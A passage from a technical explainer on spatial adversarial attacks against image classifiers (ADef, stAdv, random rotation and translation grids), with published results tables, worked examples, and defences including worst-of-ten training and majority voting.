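Simply blurring the finished field would undo part of the attack. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the displacements at pixels 2 and 4 would shrink to 0.25 and −0.25 and close only half the gap. ADef instead filters the gradient first, giving α = S(a), where S stands for the filter. It then computes

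f(p) = G · S(α)(p) / Σ_q |α(q)|²

This field still satisfies the linear equation because the filter is symmetric, meaning that pixel q has the same weight in the average at p as p has in the average at q. When two fields are multiplied together and summed, the total therefore doesn't depend on which of the two was filtered beforehand. The sum of a · S(α) equals the sum of S(a) · α, which is the sum of |α|². Dividing by this sum leaves exactly G.

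For the five-pixel strip, a narrow filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ and a wider one with weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9 give these fields:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient a | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Displacement, no filter | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Displacement, narrow filter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Displacement, wider filter | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.625 |

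All three fields close the gap, but the filtered ones also move pixels 1 and 5, which doesn't help the attack. The wider filter moves them further. The unfiltered field is by definition the shortest solution in the least-squares sense, so smoothing can only lengthen it. It lengthens the field a lot where the two sides of a stroke need to move in opposite directions, because a wide filter averages the opposing gradients and they partly cancel.

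### How the design differs from stAdv

ADef has no counterpart to stAdv's weight τ. The gap determines the length of each step, the filter determines its smoothness, and the search stops once the label changes. Unlike stAdv's penalty, ADef's least-squares criterion counts every pixel that moves, so even a translation increases it.

ADef usually stops after four to seven steps. On ImageNet, each step needs the gradient of one logit difference, so a typical attack takes about four gradient computations. On MNIST, ADef compares all nine candidate classes, which takes gradients for ten logits at every step, or roughly 44 to 70 per image. The solver in the stadv demonstration needed 73 evaluations for one digit, so ADef saves less computation on MNIST, if any.

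However, ADef does not find the smallest possible field. Each step is the smallest only for the linear approximation, and the sum of several such steps need not be the smallest field overall. ADef also minimises a least-squares criterion, whereas Alaifari and colleagues report the largest displacement. Suppose G = 1 and only two pixels matter, with a = 2 and a = 1. Least squares moves them by 0.4 and 0.2 pixels, but moving both by a third of a pixel would close the same gap and reduce the largest displacement. An attack built for a fixed displacement bound could therefore succeed on some images where ADef fails.

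### Success under a three-pixel limit

Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image and no displacement exceeded three pixels. They measured displacement on the sum of the steps, an approximation of the total field. They trained two small convolutional networks, MNIST-A and MNIST-B, on MNIST and used existing Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 networks for ImageNet. The filter width σ was ½ on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

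| Network | Accuracy before attack | ADef success rate | Average largest displacement | Average largest change in pixel value | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 px | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 px | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 px | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 px | 0.19 | 4.2 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. On ImageNet, the largest change in pixel value is about 25 times the usual limit of 2/255 for pixel-value attacks, even though the average largest displacement is just over half a pixel.

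These rates are more informative than stAdv's because they come with a displacement bound. The bound is much looser for MNIST, though, since three pixels is 11% of the width of a digit image and only 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph. The largest displacement in an image averages about 4% of the width on MNIST-A and 0.2% on Inception-v3. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable to displacement than MNIST networks. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since the second most likely of 1,000 labels often names something similar to the correct one. One of Alberti's examples changes the label from ptarmigan to partridge, a bird of the same family.

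A targeted attack can require a much larger field than an untargeted one. In another of Alberti's examples, the untargeted attack changed the label of a photograph of a fig to "grocery store" with a largest displacement of 0.90 pixels, but changing it to "gazelle" required 2.60 pixels. Similarly, Alaifari and colleagues changed the label of a handwritten 9 to 4 with 0.57 pixels but needed 2.53 to change it to 1. Their main success rates are for untargeted attacks, so they cannot be compared directly with Xiao and colleagues' targeted rates.

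Later researchers had less success with ADef. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran it at its default settings on five ImageNet networks:

| Network | Robust accuracy under ADef |
|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 12.4% |
| ResNet18 | 11.8% |
| MobileNet | 11.7% |
| DenseNet | 11.1% |
| VGG16 | 10.8% |

At a 99% success rate, the networks would have classified about 1% of images correctly. The reason for the difference is unclear. The transformer's lead here is tiny, though Shao and colleagues read the table as agreeing with their pixel-value results, in which transformers were more robust. By contrast, under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel-value attacks, their best transformer kept 59.8% accuracy and convolutional networks kept at most 16.7%.

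### What wider filters cost

To measure the effect of smoothing, Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 attack with five filter widths, keeping the three-pixel limit:

| Filter width σ | ADef success rate | Average largest displacement | Average largest change in pixel value | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 px | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 px | 0.20 | 4.1 |
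| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 px | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 px | 0.31 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 px | 0.37 | 5.5 |

The light smoothing used in the main experiment lowers the success rate by only 0.18 points and reduces the number of steps, but at σ = 8 the attack fails on almost a third of images. This is probably because a wide filter cancels opposing gradients, as in the five-pixel strip, and moves many pixels that do not help the attack.

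The average displacement at σ = 8 understates how much the fields grew, because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed, including those that needed a displacement of more than three pixels.

Those failures do not necessarily mean the images looked bad. Alaifari and colleagues caution that the three-pixel limit may be "a rather conservative measure" for smooth fields on large images. In one example, the σ = 8 attack on a photograph of a recreational vehicle counts as a failure only because its field exceeds that limit.

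A rough calculation supports them. ADef applies the filter twice, which is equivalent to applying it once with a width of σ√2. At σ = 8, the gradient at a single pixel therefore produces a bump in the field with a standard deviation of 11.3 pixels. If the bump is three pixels high, neighbouring displacements differ by at most 0.16 pixels. At σ = 1, a bump 0.6 pixels high produces differences of up to 0.25 pixels. The field that barely stays within the limit is therefore locally smoother than a typical field from the main experiment, and may bend straight lines less abruptly.

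The falling success rate therefore measures how often a smooth field of at most three pixels can fool the network, not how often a smooth field can do so without viewers noticing. Measuring the latter would require a viewer study, which Alaifari and colleagues did not run, or at least a limit on the differences between neighbouring displacements.

### A puzzling result from adversarial training

Alaifari and colleagues also trained new copies of the two MNIST networks on attacked images. One copy of each saw images from PGD, with pixel-value changes of up to 0.3, and the other saw images from ADef. They then ran both attacks on all four networks:

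| | MNIST-A, trained on PGD | MNIST-A, trained on ADef | MNIST-B, trained on PGD | MNIST-B, trained on ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef success rate | 6.67% | 54.16% | 20.35% | 45.07% |
| PGD success rate | 5.81% | 100% | 5.84% | 100% |
| Accuracy before attack | 98.36% | 98.95% | 98.74% | 98.79% |

Training on ADef roughly halved its success rate, but training on PGD reduced it much further, even though PGD moves no pixels. Alaifari and colleagues describe only the PGD-trained MNIST-A as truly robust to ADef. They add that the comparison would need to be repeated on ImageNet to be conclusive.

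One possible explanation is that ADef makes weak training images. It stops as soon as the label changes, so the network trains on images that only just fool it. On an ordinary MNIST network, these images have displacements of little more than one pixel, while the test allows up to three. PGD keeps raising the loss within its limit after the label has changed. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), doubling the bound on the stAdv images used in training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary stAdv from 54% to 76%, which fits this explanation.

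The PGD-trained networks may also be less robust than they look. If a network's output hardly changes with small changes to the input but jumps with larger ones, its gradients give an attack no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the network design behind MNIST-A, reports that after PGD training the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these ignored pixel values below a threshold. This could be a source of gradient masking.

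Such a filter could cause ADef to miss useful displacements. For example, suppose a black pixel lies beside a white stroke and the filter's threshold is 0.3. Moving the pixel's reading position half a pixel towards the stroke raises its value to 0.5, which is enough to activate the filter. But the filter's gradient is zero when the pixel's value is 0, so it doesn't lead ADef to start moving the pixel.

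Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found masking of this kind in a very similar case. They trained one MNIST network on pixel changes with a small ℓ∞ norm and another on changes with a small ℓ2 norm, then attacked both with ℓ2 changes:

| Network trained on | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under a gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 78.1% | 14.0% |
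| ℓ2 changes | 74.7% | 81.7% |

Under PGD, the network trained on a different kind of perturbation from the one tested appeared slightly more robust, as in the ADef experiment. Under the gradient-free attack, it was much less robust than the other network. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the gradient masking to threshold filters, but the presence of these filters does not prove masking, since *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports no consistent relation between the number of filters and masking. A gradient-free search for displacement fields on the PGD-trained networks would test for masking more directly, but Alaifari and colleagues did not try one.

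Later work on other datasets did not reproduce the result. Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared training on PGD with training on a multi-step displacement attack, and tested each network against four displacement attacks. Displacement training gave the higher robust accuracy in all 16 comparisons. These are the figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

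| Displacement attack | No defence | Trained on PGD | Trained on displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 36.3% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| Many gradient steps | 7.2% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| stAdv | 14.9% | 42.1% | 50.3% |
| Gradient-free | 5.8% | 35.7% | 55.7% |

Training on pixel-value changes helped against displacement even when the attack used no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain all of this benefit. But the training's disadvantage was largest against the gradient-free attack, as expected if it also masked some gradients.

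Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that networks resist only the kinds of attack they were trained on. Neither study used MNIST or ADef, so the original numbers may well be correct for the networks they came from. But they are not a good reason to expect training on pixel-value attacks to protect against displacement better than training on displacement attacks does.

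## Random rotations and translations as a black-box attack

An attacker can often fool a classifier by rotating and shifting the whole image, without computing a separate displacement for every pixel. Engstrom and colleagues describe this attack in a paper that first appeared in 2017 and was published in 2019. They point out that stAdv needs the model, or a surrogate, to compute or at least estimate gradients, whereas their attack needs only a few random, non-adaptive queries, which the attacker can choose before seeing any of the model's outputs.

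### Three parameters and three searches

With positions measured from the centre of the image, the attack moves whatever is at (u, v) to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + t_u

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + t_v

Here θ is the angle of rotation, and t_u and t_v are the horizontal and vertical shifts. With θ = 30° and a shift of three pixels to the right, a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre moves from (10, 0) to (11.7, 5). The three parameters determine all 1,568 numbers in the displacement field of an MNIST digit.

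Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They fill the empty areas with black. A viewer would notice a 30° rotation at once but still recognise the object.

Three attacks search for a harmful combination of rotation and translation. The gradient attack starts from random parameters and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, each 1% of the parameter range. It uses the same differentiable warp as stAdv and needs white-box access. The worst-of-k attack tries k random combinations, usually ten, and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. The grid attack tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in total. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart and the angles 2° apart.

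The worst-of-k and grid attacks need only the model's outputs. If any wrong label will do, the attacker needs only the predicted label, not the scores, because the label shows whether an attempt has worked.

### Accuracy under each search

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With standard training, the networks had these accuracies:

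| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random tries reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 70 percentage points. Even a single random transformation lowers it by more than 30, so a tilted camera could cause many of these errors without any attacker.

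The grid includes the unaltered image, so any image that the model classifies correctly across the whole grid was classified correctly to begin with. The last row can therefore be converted into untargeted attack success rates on initially correct images: 74% for MNIST, 97% for CIFAR-10 and 59% for ImageNet.

Rotation lowers accuracy more than translation does. Accuracy under the grid of shifts alone is 66.17% on CIFAR-10 and 60.42% on ImageNet, compared with 24.71% and 44.98% under the grid of angles alone. Combining the two matters most on MNIST, where accuracy is 89.80% under shifts and 70.98% under rotations, but only 26.02% when the attack can use both.

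Some of the resistance to translation comes from standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which crops each image at random and so shifts its contents slightly. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without cropping, accuracy under the grid of shifts fell to 46.07% on CIFAR-10 and 45.17% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, optimising a rotation and translation with 200 gradient steps works about as well as choosing one at random. This is surprising, because gradient-based search finds a successful displacement field for nearly every image.

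To find the reason, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as they varied the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots had many local maxima at which the loss was still low. The plots for MNIST images had fewer of these but contained large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. By contrast, earlier work on pixel-value attacks had found that different maxima tend to have similarly high losses, so it matters little which one the search reaches.

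A made-up example with rotation alone shows the problem. Suppose the loss for one image rises and falls smoothly between these values:

| Angle | −30° | −20° | −10° | 10° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that the network gives the wrong label only between −24° and −16°. A gradient search that starts above −10° climbs to the peak at 10° and stops there, with the label still correct. Only a start below −10° leads to the higher peak, so a search from a random angle succeeds one time in three. A single random angle falls in the failing range 13% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 76% of the time. A grid with 2° steps always finds the range.

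If a share q of the allowed transformations fools the network on a given image, at least one of k random tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For k = 10, this is 10% when q is 1%, 40% when q is 5% and 89% when q is 20%.

The share q varies a lot between images. If it were the same for every CIFAR-10 image, accuracy would fall from 60.93% after one random transformation to 0.7% after ten. It actually fell to 20.13%, so the harmful transformations must be concentrated on some of the images. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that most images have few harmful transformations, while a significant fraction fail on 20% or more of the grid.

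The rotation angles at which a network misclassifies an image need not be next to each other. Engstrom and colleagues marked all of these angles for 50 random ImageNet images and found scattered ranges with correct answers in between. They therefore doubt that the gradient-based method of Kanbak and colleagues comes close to finding the worst transformation.

Having only three parameters makes the problem worse. A search over a displacement field stops only when no small change to any of its many numbers would raise the loss, whereas a search over rotations and translations stops when this is true of just three. The pixels also have to move together, so their gradients can cancel. In the five-pixel strip used to explain ADef, the two sides of the stroke had gradients of 1 and −1. A translation moves both sides equally, so its gradient is their sum, which is zero.

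Starting the gradient search from many random points should improve it, since each starting point would also be a random try. But each start would need up to 200 forward and backward passes, whereas a random try needs one forward pass.

### Cropped corners and black borders

Rotating an image inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and leaves black triangles at the edges. The network might therefore fail because it has lost part of the object. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded every image with enough black space that no transformation could cut anything off, and trained new networks on the padded images:

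| | CIFAR-10, cropped | CIFAR-10, padded | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62% | 91.81% | 75.96% | 73.60% |
| Worst of ten | 20.13% | 25.51% | 47.83% | 29.51% |
| Grid | 2.80% | 6.55% | 31.42% | 15.38% |
| Grid, shifts only | 66.17% | 83.38% | 60.42% | 28.03% |

The attack still works when padding keeps the whole image in the frame, and on ImageNet it works better than without padding. Cropping therefore can't be the main reason the attack works, though it does seem to explain part of the effect of shifts on CIFAR-10, where padding raised accuracy under shifts alone by 17 points.

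Engstrom and colleagues also filled the areas left empty by rotation and translation with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. In that experiment, the standard CIFAR-10 network had a grid accuracy of 8.08% with black filling and 5.37% with mirrored filling, so the black borders do not explain the low accuracy either.

The filling matters more for networks trained to resist the attack. One network trained on randomly transformed images with black filling had a grid accuracy of 59.87% on test images with black filling but only 40.55% on those with mirrored filling. Training on a mixture of the two gave 56.95% with black filling and 52.60% with mirrored filling. The first network evidently learned to handle rotated images partly by adapting to their black borders.

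### Training against pixel changes does not help

Engstrom and colleagues also attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training on pixel-value changes with a small ℓ∞ norm:

| Network | Training | No attack | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Pixel changes | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
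| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel changes | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

On CIFAR-10, the training raised grid accuracy by three points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points. On MNIST, it made the network far more vulnerable, mainly to translation. Accuracy under translations alone fell from 89.80% to 34.13%, while accuracy under rotations alone hardly changed.

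Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to spatial changes are largely independent. When they combined the two kinds of attack, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

The MNIST rows are also relevant to the puzzling ADef result, in which training on pixel-value changes seemed to protect MNIST networks better than training on displacements. The network trained on pixel changes appears slightly more robust than the standard one under the gradient search, but it fails on almost every image under the grid search. A gradient attack like ADef could overestimate robustness in the same way. This evidence is only suggestive, because ADef's fields are small and local, and the gradient search also misses most of the standard network's failures.

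### Worst-of-ten training and majority voting

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. This worked well on MNIST and moderately well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, to 32.90%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points.

Worst-of-ten training applies the attack each time an image comes up. It generates ten random transformations of the image, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training. Trying the full grid for every image would multiply the training time by roughly the grid size.

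Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining. It classifies several randomly transformed copies of each incoming image, with rotations of up to 15° and translations of up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common label. If only a few scattered angles fool the network, most of the copies should not fool it.

Grid accuracy under these defences was:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
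|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random transformations, up to 30° | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40°, with voting | 98.47% | 81.52% | 56.23% |

Worst-of-ten training on ImageNet did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which was 76.14% for the network trained with rotations of up to 30°. This training probably works better than random augmentation because a single random transformation often produces an image that the network already handles well and can learn little from.

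Voting alone is less reliable. With standard training, it raised grid accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21% on ImageNet but lowered it from 26.02% to 18.80% on MNIST. It also reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unattacked images from 92.62% to 80.37%, because this network makes many mistakes on randomly rotated images.

### An independent confirmation

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ran the same 775-point grid on their own networks. Their grid accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs, were close to the earlier ones for the two defended networks:

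| Training | Engstrom and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.80% | 9.52% |
| Random transformations | 58.90% | 58.29% |
| Worst of ten | 69.17% | 71.17% |

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where standard training gave 95.48% accuracy without an attack and 18.85% under the grid attack. Networks with built-in geometric features were also vulnerable. On SVHN, the spatial transformer module of Jaderberg and colleagues, which can straighten its input, achieved 36.68% when trained without random rotations and 79.28% when trained with them.

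To check whether 775 combinations were enough, they also tried a grid of 7,500. This lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks with worst-of-ten training by only a further one to three points, so the coarser grid misses some failures, but not many.

Their own defence adds a penalty to worst-of-ten training. If x is the original image, y its label and x′ the transformed version, the network minimises

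loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

D measures how much the network's outputs for the two versions differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term trains the network to classify the transformed image correctly, and the second trains it to give the same answer for both versions. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.17% to 77.47%. Training with this penalty and a single random transformation gave 73.22%, better than worst-of-ten training without the penalty.

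Yang and colleagues confirm that the gradient search is a weak attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 89.87% under the gradient search and 69.74% under the grid. The search was still useful in training, where five gradient steps per image gave their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.93%. This may be because training needs only fairly difficult images, and a search that misses the worst angle on one pass can find it on another. A robustness test has to find the worst angle for each image, so the gradient search greatly overstates robustness.

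### Tests of newer models

Recent studies still find that small shifts and rotations change vision models' outputs, but they don't repeat the test over the three-parameter grid. The figures of 2.80% and 31.42% come from the older convolutional networks, so they should not be quoted for current models. The evidence that models remain vulnerable is stronger for translation than for rotation.

In the closest counterpart to the old experiment, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested vision transformers on ImageNet in *Alias-Free ViT*. They applied every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all 169 versions correctly.

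| Network | No attack | Worst of 169 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% |
| Alias-free XCiT-Nano | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| Alias-free XCiT-Small | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The ordinary XCiT-Small lost 11 points of accuracy and the smaller XCiT-Nano lost almost 20. The older ResNet-50 had lost 15.5 points under shifts alone, but those shifts were up to 24 pixels. The newer networks lost a similar amount to much smaller shifts, although the finer grid and wrapped edges prevent an exact comparison.

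A transformer is sensitive to shifts partly because it divides the image into fixed square patches, so shifting the image by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also attach a code to each patch to indicate its position. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that these codes also make it harder for the model to treat a rotated image like an upright one.

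Michaeli and Soudry removed most of the weakness by filtering out fine detail before each reduction in resolution and using a form of attention whose output shifts along with its input. The change barely reduced accuracy but increased training time for XCiT-Small from 69 to 487 hours. They did not design it to handle rotation.

For vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, the measured effects are smaller. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated images by 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off, and separately shifted them sideways by up to 16 pixels. They counted the share of images on which at least one version changed the model's answer:

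| Model | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 27% | 14% |

These figures count changed answers, which are not always errors, because the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend on the angle of the picture, and the new answer may be the correct one. Trying two rotations is also a much weaker search than trying 31, so a determined attacker would probably do better. However, rewording the question without touching the image changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers in about a third of cases, so part of what Rosenfeld and colleagues measured may be general instability rather than a specific weakness to moving the image. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old.

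Newer models seem to handle rotated photographs well. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether one image was a rotation of another. It recognised 99% of the photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, but only 53% of the printed letters turned by 10° to 90°. A model can fail this test and still name the object correctly. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) similarly reports that many vision-language models can read an image both upright and upside down, but can't predict from the upright version what it would show when turned upside down.

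Qiu and colleagues also compared the internal features that four image encoders computed for written characters before and after rotation. The features stayed similar up to about 30°, the limit in the original attack. This suggests modern encoders may be less fragile in that range, but the label could still change at a few angles even if the features are similar on average.

*What DINO saw* (2026) used features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, to outline objects in photographs. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines scored 0.762 on unaltered images, 0.760 after a single wrapped shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation. The shift made little difference on average, but the experiment did not search for the worst shift for each image. Position can matter in other ways too. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that vision-language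 models are more accurate on objects near the edge of the image than near the centre.

Researchers are still developing defences that transform the image before classifying it. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, adapted the straightening module of Jaderberg and colleagues to transformers. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, instead generate several rotated versions of each image and use two large pretrained models to choose the most typical-looking one. Like majority voting, this doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it uses only the chosen version instead of counting votes across all of them. On CIFAR-10 images rotated in steps of 45°, a small ResNet was 72.1% accurate with this method alone, 72% with random rotations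 in training and 73.2% with both. These are averages over rotations, so accuracy at the worst angle for each image would be lower.

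## Displacement fields and random rotations compared

stAdv and ADef choose a separate displacement for every pixel, whereas a rotation and translation attack moves the whole picture using three numbers. A displacement field has two numbers per pixel, which makes 2,048 parameters for a 32 × 32 image and 178,802 for a 299 × 299 photograph.

| | Displacement field (stAdv, ADef) | Random rotation and translation |
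|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 32 × 32 image | 2,048 | 3 |
| Parameters, 299 × 299 image | 178,802 | 3 |
| Access | Gradients of the target or a surrogate model | Predicted labels |
| Work per image | About 4 to 70 gradient computations for ADef, 73 in one stadv run | 10 predictions, or up to 775 for the grid |
| Furthest a pixel moves | About 1 pixel on average for ADef, no limit for stAdv | 11 pixels for a 30° rotation at 32 × 32, 109 at 299 × 299 |
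| Visibility | Often hard to notice at a glance | Obvious at 30°, but the object stays recognisable |
| Goal in the main experiments | A chosen label for stAdv, any wrong label for ADef | Any wrong label |

The random attack needs less access to the model than ADef, but a thorough search takes at least as much computation. On a photograph, ADef typically finishes after about four gradient computations, while the grid attack may need hundreds of predictions.

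### Why a grid works only for three parameters

The number of points in a grid is the product of the number of values tried for each parameter. For rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues tried 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. A grid with only two values for each of the 2,048 numbers in a small image's displacement field would have 2^2048 points, or about 10^616.

Even if the search is restricted to smooth fields, there are too many to try them all. If an attacker sets the displacement at only 16 control points, in a four-by-four grid, and interpolates between them, the field has 32 parameters. Trying three values for each gives 1.9 × 10^15 combinations, which would take 59 years at a million predictions per second. The attacker therefore needs gradients or some other way to choose each attempt using the results of earlier ones.

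### What stAdv charges for simple motions

The smoothness penalty in stAdv adds up the length of f(p) − f(q) over all neighbouring pixels p and q, where f is the displacement field. In a translation, f is the same at every pixel, so the penalty is zero however far the image moves.

A rotation about the centre has f(p) = Rp − p, where R is the rotation matrix. If q is one pixel away from p, write e = q − p for the step between them. Then

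f(q) − f(p) = (Rq − q) − (Rp − p) = Re − e

The expression no longer depends on the position p, so a pair of pixels at the corner incurs the same penalty as a pair at the centre. The vectors e and Re both have length 1 and have an angle θ between them, so the distance between their tips is 2 sin(θ/2), which is 0.518 for a rotation of 30°.

A 28 × 28 image has 27 × 28 = 756 horizontal pairs of neighbours and 756 vertical pairs. The penalty counts each pair twice, giving 3,024 terms. With displacements in pixels, the penalty for a 30° rotation is therefore 3,024 × 0.518 ≈ 1,565 before weighting. Adding a translation doesn't change the penalty, because it cancels in every difference between neighbouring displacements.

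| Motion of a 28 × 28 image | Cost per pair | L_flow | τ · L_flow, with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by any distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 1° | 0.017 | 53 | 2.6 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.174 | 527 | 26 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.518 | 1,565 | 78 |
| Shrinking by 9% | 0.1 | 302 | 15 |

If an attack has a logit margin of 3 to overcome, the smoothness penalty outweighs the gain once the rotation exceeds about 1.1° on an MNIST digit, or 0.01° on a 299 × 299 photograph, where the penalty has 356,408 terms. The unit of displacement that Xiao and colleagues used is uncertain, but if it was half the image's width, the penalty for rotating an MNIST digit by 30° would still be 5.6. stAdv is therefore unlikely to find the large rotations that the grid attack relies on, even though a viewer would still recognise the object.

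The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes stAdv as setting a fixed limit on total variation instead of penalising it. An attacker could still translate the image any distance under that version. ADef instead sums the squared displacements, so translating a 28 × 28 image by one pixel adds 784 to the sum, while moving a 5 × 5 block by one pixel adds 25.

### Free translations that the search can miss

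With κ = 0, stAdv's objective reaches its minimum of 0 for any translation that produces the target label, because the margin and the penalty are both zero. The stadv demonstration ended at 3.04, so either no translation would have turned the digit 0 into a 2 or the solver failed to find one.

A search starting from the zero field could easily miss such a translation. Each pixel's gradient depends only on the brightness of the pixels right next to it, so it contains little information about what a three-pixel shift would do. The gradients on the two sides of a pen stroke also tend to cancel when the whole image moves, as they did in the five-pixel strip.

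The route to a useful translation may also pass through worse images. Suppose shifting a digit to the right changes the adversarial loss as follows:

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_adv | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0 |

Suppose a three-pixel translation would bring the objective to 0, but its first pixel makes the objective worse. Suppose also that bending one stroke steadily lowers the loss from 3 to 0, with a final penalty of 2. A search that accepts only improvements follows the bend, which improves the objective immediately, and stops at an objective of 2.

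Starting from random displacements, as the stadv demonstration does, barely helps. If each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 pixel, the average in each direction over a 28 × 28 image is typically about 0.02 pixels, so the starting field contains almost no translation. Starting separate searches from several whole-image translations would help more.

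Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, report that an attack of this kind tends to rearrange pixels in particular regions instead of transforming the whole image, whatever the value of τ. They suggest that small local moves are enough where colours change sharply, and that nothing in the optimisation describes a global motion. Their evidence is a set of example images, which don't show how often a translation would have succeeded.

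### Different images and different weaknesses

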